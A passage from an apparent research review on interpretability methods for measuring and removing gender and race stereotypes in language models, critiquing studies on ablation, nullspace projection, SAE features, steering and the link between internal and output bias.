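The obvious test is to ablate a component, then measure stereotyping and gender knowledge separately. A drop in stereotyping alone doesn't show that the component is specific to stereotypes, because the same result can occur in a model that has nothing specific to stereotypes.

In an invented example, a model has a single gender signal, which it uses as the log-odds of "she" over "he". An ablation removes three quarters of the signal everywhere.

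| Prompt | Signal before | Probability of "she" before | Signal after | Probability of "she" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 56% |
| The actress said that | 8 | 99.97% | 2 | 88% |

The ablation has almost removed the stereotype, and the model still prefers "she" for the actress. It weakened both prompts' signals by the same proportion, but the actress prompt started with a stronger signal, so enough remained for the model to prefer the correct pronoun. A test that counts correct pronouns would therefore show no loss of gender knowledge. Measuring probabilities instead would reveal some of the damage.

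Neuropsychologists have the same problem with brain injuries. A patient who fails a hard task and passes an easy one may have general damage, not damage to an ability that only the hard task needs. They therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and call the pair a double dissociation. For a language model, it would look like this:

| | Stereotype ("she" after "nurse") | Gender knowledge ("she" after "actress") |
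|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | Falls | Stays the same |
| Intervention B | Stays the same | Falls |

Weakening or strengthening the single signal in the invented model could not produce the second row, because any change that left the nurse prompt unaffected would leave the actress prompt unaffected too. Getting the results in both rows is therefore evidence that the stereotype and the knowledge depend on at least partly different things, although they may still share a great deal. Intervention B is useful only as a control, since nobody wants a model that keeps its stereotypes but loses the meaning of "actress", and this makes it easy to leave out.

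### The argument from shared components

Some researchers doubt that any intervention can remove a gender bias and leave the model's knowledge of gender intact. A model learns from word co-occurrence both that "she" follows "actress" and that "she" follows "nurse". Nothing in the training text marks the first pattern as a definition and the second as a stereotype, so training does little to make the model store them separately. Both patterns also raise the score of the same word, "she". If the same components produce both, an intervention that removes the bias will also remove the knowledge.

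Veloso and Schütze found that stereotypical and factual circuits overlap, which fits this argument. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) warn that if a bias is entangled with a model's ability to recognise a demographic group, removing the bias could harm the model wherever it needs that ability.

However, two behaviours can share an attention head or a neuron but use different directions within it. They can also share only the last steps of a computation. "Nurse" and "actress" produce different activations, so a researcher can intervene at "nurse" before its gender signal reaches any shared component. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with word vectors when they removed the gender direction only from words that aren't gendered by definition. Their method is selective because a person decided in advance which words to leave alone. Such a list is much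 harder to write for a CV, where a model might infer gender from a hobby or a career break.

The argument therefore gives good reason to expect damage when researchers remove a shared component everywhere, but it doesn't prove that every removal is unselective. Whether a removal is selective depends on how the particular model stores the information.

### Iterative nullspace projection

One well-known method makes no attempt to spare gender knowledge. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to remove an attribute so thoroughly that no linear classifier could recover it. Ablating one gender direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors and Bouchouchi and colleagues with language models, doesn't achieve this, because other directions also predict gender. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes them one after another:

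1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights, scaled to length one, form a direction w.
2. Ablate w from every vector. All the vectors now have the same position along w, namely zero, so the classifier can't tell them apart. (The vectors x for which x·w is zero make up the nullspace of w.)
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It has to use a direction at right angles to the first.
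4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words as male and 7,500 as female by their position between "he" and "she", added 7,500 neutral words and ran INLP for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was already down to 54.4% after ten rounds, whereas removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. After INLP, the words also no longer formed the male and female clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found after earlier debiasing methods.

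But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender of 85.0% of the words. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because INLP protects an attribute only from linear classifiers. That protection is weak in the middle of a language model, because the later layers aren't linear and might use the remaining information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a variant that replaces the linear classifiers with neural networks.

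Each word's neighbours changed less than one would expect from the classifier's accuracy. Before the treatment, a profession's position on the gender direction correlated at 0.852 with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that originally leaned the same way. Afterwards the correlation was still 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may count as male by this measure only because it lies close to other scientific words.

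INLP can also change more than gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. Most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the later rounds were probably removing something else. INLP did score better on WEAT, and on one test it raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. That increase is welcome, but it is still an off-target effect that nobody had predicted from the goal of removing gender.

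The training labels are a bigger problem for a claim of selectivity. They come from each word's position between "he" and "she", which reflects both definitional gender and stereotype. INLP therefore learns to remove both, and the better it works, the less gender knowledge a linear classifier can recover.

This loss may not matter if the system has only one job. Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to classifiers that predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short online biography. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of women and men in a profession who are classified correctly. If a classifier correctly identifies 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.20. For a classifier that used activations from BERT, INLP reduced the typical gap across professions (the root mean square) from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to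 75.2%. This task doesn't require knowledge of gender, so the experiment can't show whether a language model could lose a stereotype without also losing its knowledge of gender.

### SHIFT and the nurses and professors

INLP needs labelled examples in which gender and profession vary separately. Marks and colleagues designed the SHIFT method for cases where no such examples exist. They trained classifiers on biographies from the same collection, but used only those of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every answer right by detecting gender alone.

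Each classifier consisted of a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, and a linear layer trained on its activations. In SHIFT, the researchers first estimate which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. A person then examines the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judges whether the feature is relevant to profession. The researchers ablate the features judged irrelevant, and can then retrain the linear layer on the same biased biographies.

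Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features in Pythia, of which they judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 in Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

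| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
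| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After SHIFT and retraining, the classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features did almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. Ablating neurons worked much worse, even when the researchers used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender answers. It raised Pythia's accuracy only to 75.5% and lowered Gemma's to 65.1%. Marks and colleagues explain that these neurons also carried information about profession. This supports one reply to the shared-components argument, since two properties that shared neurons could be separated as features.

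Critics later repeated the Pythia experiment and found that it needed only a few simple SAE features. Ten of the 55 ablated features came from the word embeddings, so they respond to individual words before the model processes them in context. Ablating only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, with 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating only the 45 deeper features gave 84% and 58.5%.

The critics then tried a method that didn't use SAEs. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on activations from an early layer. Its accuracy was 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group. At the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, the same approach reached only 86.5%. With another model, a classifier that used only the word embeddings reached 92.7%.

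These results show that the task is too easy to test whether deeper features are useful. The critics agree that the results don't show SHIFT is a bad method, and they note that later studies of similar methods have had promising results on harder data. Deleting "she" also requires the researcher to already know that gender is the problem. SHIFT is supposed to help when nobody knows which unwanted signal a classifier has learned, and the objection doesn't rule out that use.

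SHIFT's selectivity is limited in the same way as INLP's. It preserved knowledge of profession but removed gender. Marks and colleagues had no reason to check whether the ablated model could still distinguish an actress from an actor, because their classifier didn't need that distinction.

### Stereotypes and name recognition in Gemma

Shan and Mueller ran this kind of check. They asked Gemma-2-9B to label each word in lists of eight. Some lists contained names, which the model had to label as male or female, or as Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. Others contained jobs, such as nurse or engineer, with the same labels. The model's accuracy on 400 names measured its ability to recognise gender and race. Its answers about 41 jobs measured its stereotypes, because a job doesn't determine a person's gender or race.

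For each job, the stereotype score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and an even split:

score = Σ P(c) · log₂(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is the share it would have in an even split. The score is 0 if the model uses all labels equally often. If it always gives the same label, the score is 1 for gender and 2 for race. (The size of the published scores implies logarithms to base 2.)

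Shan and Mueller selected SAE features in two main ways. The attribution method estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the probability of the model's answer. The correlation method selects features whose activation strength correlates with a demographic label, whether or not they affect the answer. With each method, they ablated the top 100 features per layer, selecting the features on one task and testing the ablation on others.

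| Features selected on | Method | Name accuracy | Stereotype score for jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: no ablation | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of jobs | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race of jobs | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender: no ablation | | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
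| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender of jobs | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender of jobs | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

The race results come close to a double dissociation. Ablating the attribution features from the name task lowered the stereotype score by 34% and name accuracy by only two points. Ablating the correlation features from the job task lowered name accuracy by almost 14 points and raised the stereotype score by 11%. This pattern would be surprising if a single race signal produced both behaviours.

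However, general damage to the model could also produce this result, because the stereotype score measures only how unevenly the model uses its labels. An ablation that made the model less certain would spread its answers about jobs more evenly across the labels without changing its answers about obvious names. An ablation that made the model favour one label for everything would lower name accuracy and raise the stereotype score. Neither ablation would need to affect a component specific to stereotypes.

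The features give some reason to suspect this. The top attribution features that Shan and Mueller describe respond to dates and numbers, technical writing and computer code, not to race or gender. The researchers suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with demographic groups. But the prompts are lists in a rigid format and contain no formal prose about anyone, so features for code or numbers may be active because of the format.

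Changing the format so that the model wrote the label before the word instead of after it also reversed the race result. Every ablation increased the stereotype score for race, and name accuracy fell substantially. The gender scores still improved in most cases, but name accuracy again fell.

In the original format, the gender ablations all preserved name accuracy but had little effect on the stereotype. The best result in the table is a fall of 6%, from 0.686 to 0.644, and three of the 41 jobs (cook, CEO and supervisor) account for nearly all of it. Each job appears only eight times in the lists. A job scores 1 if it gets the same gender all eight times and 0.46 if it gets it seven times. The reported scores for CEO and supervisor each fell by exactly that difference, 0.54, so the ablation may have changed only one answer for each. Because no gender ablation damaged name recognition, the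 second row of the double dissociation is empty. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the stereotype fell by about 24%, also without a loss of name accuracy, but Shan and Mueller treat this result as secondary because that model recognised race poorly.

Ablation did more damage to other abilities. The researchers also asked the model what level of education each job requires and compared its answers with American employment statistics. Ablating the attribution features for the gender of jobs reduced the gender stereotype by 3.5% but increased the error in its answers about education by 34%. It also raised the perplexity of the model's lists, a measure of how improbable they are under another language model, by 70.5%, so those features also seem to matter for producing clean output.

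Ablating attribution features selected on the education task did even more harm, raising the education error by 75.5%. The model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many jobs, including in all its answers for teachers, a failure that Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Ablating the correlation features instead lowered the error by 30.7%, but it also reduced the share of doctorate answers for lawyers from 100% to 43%, although American lawyers normally hold a doctoral-level law degree.

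The best evidence for selectivity in the study comes from Winogender, one of the pronoun datasets that Vig and colleagues used. In 240 of its 720 sentences, the pronoun conflicts with the usual gender of the occupation. Ablating the attribution features for the gender of jobs raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480 barely changed (about 83% before and 82% after, calculated from the published averages). The gain was confined to the sentences where a stereotype would mislead the model, which general damage wouldn't explain well.

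But the three other ways of selecting features worked almost as well, with accuracies between 78.3% and 78.9% on the conflicting sentences. Two of them had slightly increased the gender stereotype in the list task. It is hard to see how the same features could cause the stereotype in one test but not the other. Ablating random features would show how much of the gain in accuracy depends on which features are selected.

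Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition are "mechanistically independent", but they also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition. Their results support the more modest conclusion that reducing a stereotype score doesn't always destroy the related knowledge, since in one model and one format an ablation greatly reduced a race stereotype score with little loss of name recognition. For gender, the evidence against the shared-components argument is weaker. Recognising that Mary is probably a woman is also only part of gender knowledge, and the study didn't test words such as "actress" or pronouns already given in a text.

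### Measuring what else changed

Removal experiments often report one bias score, which can improve for the wrong reason. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

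A summary score can improve even when the model produces the stereotype as often as before. In an invented example, a model gives a sentence a stereotyped ending 40% of the time, an anti-stereotyped one 30% of the time and an irrelevant one 30% of the time. After steering, the stereotyped share is still 40%, but the anti-stereotyped share has risen to 45% and the irrelevant share has fallen to 15%. Stereotyped endings have fallen from 57% to 47% of the relevant endings, so the bias appears to have gone.

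Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that a steering direction overlaps with more unrelated behaviours. The result they are trying to explain matters for anyone who uses a chatbot, because companies fine-tune their models before releasing them.

Steering can still improve benchmark scores. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used questions from the BBQ benchmark to compute a steering direction for each of eight kinds of bias, including age, gender and race. Directions tuned on BBQ improved scores by an average of 12.8% on BBQ itself, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third. A higher score on any of these benchmarks doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of gender.

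*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity that researchers should check. General specificity means the model remains fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps the abilities most closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps those related abilities when the inputs change. For a gender stereotype, a control test would check whether the model still recognizes gender from "actress", names and stated pronouns, and a robustness test would repeat the check with other wordings. By this standard, the reversed lists in Shan and Mueller's study were a robustness test, and the race ablations failed it.

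Such tests are rare. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested general specificity, one tested control specificity, another partly tested it, and none tested robustness. The benchmark *SteeringControl* (2025) does separate the behaviour researchers try to change from other behaviours that may change with it. Steering can have unexpected side effects. Anthropic tested 29 features and found that a gender feature altered age bias.

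Goyal and Daumé's own experiments weren't about social bias. In one, they steered four open models with up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still mostly refused requests that really were harmful, although some methods made two Llama models 7 to 10 points less safe on these. But the steered models were worse than before at resisting harmful requests worded adversarially. In a second experiment, the researchers steered models to rely on a supplied text rather than their own memory. The models could still answer from memory when there was no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often. In both experiments, steering passed the control test but failed the robustness test.

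One of the methods they tested tries to build selectivity into the direction itself. It learns a target direction t for the behaviour to remove and a control direction c, of length one, for the related behaviour to keep. It then ablates only the part of t that is at right angles to c:

v = t − (t·c)c

Researchers could try this with gender by learning t from "nurse" and "electrician" and c from "actress" and "actor". If t is (0.8, 0.6) and c is (1, 0), then v is (0, 0.6), and ablating along v leaves the model's position on c unchanged. If t and c are identical, v is zero and there is nothing to ablate. The method can therefore work only if the stereotype and the knowledge have different directions. Even then, it protects only the knowledge that lies along c, and later layers may also use gender information from other directions.

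## Combining internal measures, output metrics and interventions

A removal experiment can show that a component affects a stereotype score, but not how closely the bias in a model's activations matches the bias in its text. Some researchers therefore measure a bias in the activations, measure it again in the output, and then intervene on the activations to see whether the output changes. They are responding to older research in which measures of intrinsic and extrinsic bias often disagreed.

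### Weak correlations in embeddings and early language models

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested whether WEAT predicts bias in applications. The researchers trained word embeddings with word2vec and fastText and varied how biased they were, either by removing some sentences from the training text beforehand or by moving word pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart afterwards. After each change they recalculated WEAT and trained an application on the new vectors. One application resolved pronouns in English, and the others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The extrinsic measure was the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) or recall (the share of real cases it finds).

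Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between WEAT and the precision and recall gaps held in every condition. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps with word2vec embeddings but none with fastText. For English hate speech, its correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when the researchers had altered the finished vectors and moderately negative when they had altered the training text. The Spanish tests showed no positive correlation overall. With unaltered English fastText embeddings, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with unaltered word2vec embeddings it was 4 points lower.

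Part of the mismatch may come from WEAT's formula, because a treatment that weakens every association in proportion leaves the effect size unchanged.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared fairness metrics across 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each metric, they calculated a score for every group, such as Black, White and Asian people, and used the variance of these scores as the measure of a model's bias. When they correlated the variances from different metrics across the models, only a few of the correlations were significantly positive.

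Cao and colleagues included CEAT, which adapts WEAT to language models, among their intrinsic metrics. CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words, but three of the four output metrics they compared it with concern toxic text, so they recalculated it with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words. Each cell shows the correlation before and after this change.

| Output metric | Gender | Race | Religion |
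|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in toxicity detection (Jigsaw) | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Errors in hate speech detection (HateXplain) | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text (BOLD) | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text (BOLD) | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity metrics rose, which supports the idea that the two measures had been measuring different things. But most remained modest, and the 0.91 correlation comes from at most 12 models, because Cao and colleagues left seven out of the text-generation tests. Variance also doesn't show which group fares worse. A model that writes more toxic text about women gets the same score as one that writes more toxic text about men by the same margin, so two metrics can correlate strongly even if they show the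 model disadvantaging different groups.

Matching the stereotype metrics helped less. When Cao and colleagues restricted two of them to the same four racial groups, the correlation rose from −0.18 to 0.08. It rose to 0.02 when they used the same source of text for both, but neither result was distinguishable from zero.

### When matching the measures helps

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the WEAT comparison with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations were now moderate to high for pronoun resolution but still close to zero for hate speech. Even where WEAT was a good predictor, it could not replace the application test, because an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

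Using the same dataset for two measures can also make them agree for the wrong reason. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic metric that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic metrics calculated on the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic metric was calculated on a different dataset, so the earlier agreement may have depended on properties of the shared texts.

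How well an internal measure tracks bias in outputs also depends on the metric. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several intrinsic measures with bias in classifiers that predict a person's profession from a biography. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the classifiers' bias, while scores on a popular set of stereotyped sentence pairs correlated less. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only five models.

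Two measures of a model's output can also conflict. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames. In one task, each model was given only a surname and distributed 100 probability points over universities or schools of different status. In another, it scored applicants whose records were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones, but its scores for the applicants were practically equal. In five of the eight models, the difference in applicants' scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

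The correlation between association and decisions across the eight models was 0.20. This is nearly uninformative, because with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The decision effects were also so small that there was little variation to predict. The contrast within Gemini is better evidence that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions in a given task.

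### One set of prompts for every measurement

Bouchouchi and colleagues suspected that earlier correlations were weak because the measures used different prompts, datasets and definitions of bias. They designed a pipeline that uses the same sentences throughout:

1. They combined 14 professions with six neutral openings, such as "My friend" and "A person I met", to make prompts like "My friend is a nurse".
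2. The model continued each prompt ten times, which gave 60 texts per profession. A larger Llama model labelled each text female, male or neutral, with instructions to rely only on explicit signs such as pronouns.
3. For each profession they calculated bias = (F − M) / (F + M + N), where F, M and N are the numbers of female, male and neutral texts. The result runs from −1 (all male) to 1 (all female).
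4. They calculated a gender direction at every layer from pairs such as "woman" and "man", and projected the activation at the prompt's last token onto it. Averaging over the six openings gave each profession one internal score per layer.
5. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the professions' internal scores and their output bias.
6. They ablated the gender direction at every layer and token, and generated the texts again.

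The polarisation score summarises the output bias of all the professions:

polarisation = average of |bias − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

where μ is the average bias of the professions. If three professions score 0.8, 0 and −0.8, then μ is 0 and the polarisation is 0.53.

The pipeline has two controls. Bouchouchi and colleagues repeated the measurements for sports, which also have gender stereotypes, and for months, languages, diseases and colours, which they expected to have few or none. They also compared the spread of the internal scores with the spread along 200 random directions, to check that any spread was related to gender.

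In Llama 3.1 8B, professions and sports were spread much more widely along the gender direction than the four control concepts were. The control concepts were spread about as widely along it as along random directions. The internal scores of professions had a high rank correlation with output bias from the earliest layers onwards, but for the control concepts the correlation was close to zero. Ablating the gender direction reduced the polarisation of professions from 0.44 to 0.08.

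### Professions within a model and differences between models

The high correlation partly reflects the choice of professions. Many of the 14, such as nurse, secretary, butcher and electrician, are strongly stereotyped. If seven lean female and seven lean male, an internal measure that sorted them into the right groups but ordered them at random within each group would still have an expected rank correlation of 0.75. A sample with more professions in the middle would show whether the internal score also predicts finer differences.

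The result also doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because it answers a different question. Bouchouchi and colleagues compared professions within one model, whereas Cao and colleagues compared models with one another. Both could be right, as in this invented example:

| | Internal score: nurse, teacher, electrician | Output bias: nurse, teacher, electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 0, −3 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
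| Model B | 1, 0, −1 | 0.9, 0, −0.9 |

Within each model, the professions have the same order by internal score as by output bias, so the rank correlation is 1. But Model A has the larger internal spread and the smaller output bias, so a company that used the internal score to choose the less biased model would choose the wrong one.

Similarly, output bias fell substantially when Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to reduce gender bias. But its rank correlation with the internal scores decreased only slightly, because the professions largely kept their order.

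### What the ablation supports

The ablation is good evidence for a use claim, because removing the direction changed what the model wrote. The effect was also large. The researchers derived the direction from explicitly gendered words, not from the professions, so they had not fitted it to the result.

The ablation result is much weaker evidence for a selectivity claim. A direction calculated from "woman" and "man" carries factual gender by construction, and the ablation removes that direction from every token at every layer. A model that could no longer represent anyone's gender would have polarisation close to zero, because it would write neutral texts or choose pronouns without regard to profession. Bouchouchi and colleagues didn't test whether the ablated model still writes "she" after "My sister is a nurse" or "he" after a text has already used "he". They tested general knowledge and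 instruction-following before and after fine-tuning, but report no such tests after ablation.

They also used the random directions only as a baseline for the internal score and didn't ablate any. Ablating a random direction would be an easy control to pass, because removing one arbitrary direction out of thousands usually changes little. Ablating a direction that carries other information the model needs, such as the difference between singular and plural, would be a harder test of whether the effect is specific to gender.

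Polarisation has another weakness, which affects the fine-tuning results. Bouchouchi and colleagues deliberately treat neutral text as unbiased. Fine-tuning moved the bias score for "electrician" from −0.90 to −0.17. With 60 texts, two very different models could produce the second number:

| | Female | Male | Neutral | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly balanced | 25 | 35 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Mostly neutral | 0 | 10 | 50 | −0.17 |

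In the second row, the model mentions gender less often, which may be exactly what a developer wants, but every electrician with a stated gender is still a man. The fine-tuned models did write more neutral text. Reporting the share of women among the gendered texts would show how much of the improvement came from the increase in neutral text.

Fine-tuning also weakened the internal associations, although the study's title says that alignment doesn't reduce encoded bias. The spread of the professions along the gender direction fell towards the random baseline but stayed above it. When an adversarial prompt brought the stereotypes back, ablating the gender direction reduced polarisation from 0.39 to 0.11. This suggests the remaining associations still affect the output in some contexts.

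The researchers then tried two more realistic tasks. Fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 when the model wrote reading exercises for people learning English, but did not reduce it when the model wrote bedtime stories about the same professions. In the published examples, the fine-tuned model responded to a request for an exercise about a librarian by describing librarians in general and using "they", but it invented a nurse named Emma when asked for a story about a nurse. These examples suggest that the model may have mainly learned to avoid mentioning gender, which is harder in a story because stories usually need a particular character.

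The story results are also the best argument for the pipeline. A developer who tested only the short prompts would have concluded that fine-tuning had largely solved the problem, while the internal scores were a reason to keep testing. But the internal scores also stayed well above the baseline for the exercises, where fine-tuning did work. A developer could therefore infer from the scores that some bias might return, but not in which task.

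### Stereotypes in a chat model

*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) also compared internal and output bias within models, using seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation was 0.55 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 0.39 in BERT, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The pattern was inconsistent in the base version of Llama 2.

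A correlation of 0.55 means the internal measure accounts for about 30% of the variation in the output, and the reported p-value implies a sample of only about 35 data points. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning is associated with clearer agreement between representation and output. This is possible, but they compared only one base model with its chat version. A chat model also follows prompts more reliably, so its answers may just be easier to score. The comparison with BERT is even harder to interpret, because BERT filled in missing words while the Llama models continued stories.

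The agreement after instruction tuning does not contradict the weaker agreement that Bouchouchi and colleagues found in the reading exercises after fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning specifically targeted gender bias in the output, whereas instruction tuning mostly teaches a model to be a useful assistant.

### Probes and attention without an intervention

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* combines output tests, attention scores and probes, but includes no intervention. It examines chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to think step by step before answering. The researchers gave five open models multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and an "unknown" option, which was always correct.

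The effect on the output depended on the model. On the BBQ benchmark, chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of "unknown" answers from 43% to 76% in Llama 3 8B and from 64% to 95% in Mistral 7B. The results for the Qwen models are unclear because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B with chain-of-thought prompting, one table gives 97% "unknown" answers on BBQ and another gives 55%. For Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary prompting, the main table lists 99.89% "unknown" answers and a bias score of −1, but by the study's formula, a score of −1 would require the anti-stereotyped answer to every question.

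The attention analysis uses only Qwen models. The researchers measured whether each attention head attended more to the stereotyped or the anti-stereotyped option, and found that certain heads attended more to whichever one the model had chosen. They describe these heads as apparently decisive for the answer. But they calculated the scores after appending the model's answer to the prompt, so the heads may have attended more to that option because the model had already chosen it.

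The probes have a similar problem. According to the appendix, they read the activation at the answer token, so they may only be detecting the answer the model has just given. The researchers acknowledge that information leakage may have inflated the probes' accuracy. Some of the test sets were also small, with only about 40 examples for StereoSet, one of the four benchmarks.

The study concludes that chain-of-thought prompting changes bias only superficially, because the probes remained accurate in most cases. However, such probes would remain accurate even if the prompting had removed every stereotype, as long as the model still gave different types of answer. The three measurements appear to support one another, but two of them may only be detecting the result of the third. Ablating the heads before the model answers would better test whether they influence its choice.

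### Female associations and male answers

Internal and output measures appear to point in opposite directions in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026). The researchers used an image generator to make pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. They asked four vision-language models to guess whether each person was male or female.

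Most guesses were male, even for occupations that mostly employ women. Depending on the model, it guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers and 72% to 97% of the babysitters. The image generator may have contributed by drawing figures with male proportions that the annotator didn't notice. A small test with real photographs of construction workers and medical staff gave closely matching results, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

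For the internal measure, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the activation for each patch of the picture with the vectors of male and female words, then scored the balance between female and male words among the 20 nearest. Shuffling the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal, so the score depends on gender. In the middle layers, the scores for occupations such as florist and hairdresser leaned female, although the models usually output "male".

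The researchers call this a decoupling of representation and output. But the occupations were in roughly the same order by internal score and by output. Those with mostly female answers had the highest internal scores (peaks of about 50% to 80% on a normalised scale). Those with female internal associations but male answers had lower scores (about 25% to 40%), and those with male internal associations had the lowest. A graded association combined with a constant preference for "male" would produce this pattern. The rank correlation used by Bouchouchi and colleagues would show agreement, while comparing signs would show disagreement for the middle group.

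The female signal in the picture's activations also fell in the last layers, and the researchers infer that the models suppress it before answering. This doesn't follow from the layer measurements. A model computes its answer at the last text token, which gets information from the picture through attention in earlier layers, so the final layer's output at the picture's tokens comes too late to affect the answer. Suppression slightly earlier could affect it, but only if the last text token was still getting information about gender from the picture at that point.

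The interventions are more informative. In one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the researchers ablated a gender direction from the picture's activations at layer 16. The share of nurses labelled female fell from 65% (13 of 20 pictures) to 30% (6 of 20). For preschool teachers, it fell from 60% to 40%. In a second experiment, they took the difference between pictures of visibly female and visibly male people and added it to the activations. This raised the share of female answers from about 22% to 100%, while a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

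This random control rules out general damage as an explanation for the steering result. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on an association between florists and women, because a vector made from pictures of women may make the model represent the person as a woman. The ablation tests this more directly, but the samples are small and it had no random control.

### When representing race goes with less bias

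All the pipelines so far are based on the assumption that a stronger internal signal should produce more bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the opposite happened. It compares the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to behave acceptably. Explicit prompts asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to assign "black" and "white" to pairs of words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

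| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts: biased answers | 49.6% | 8.1% |
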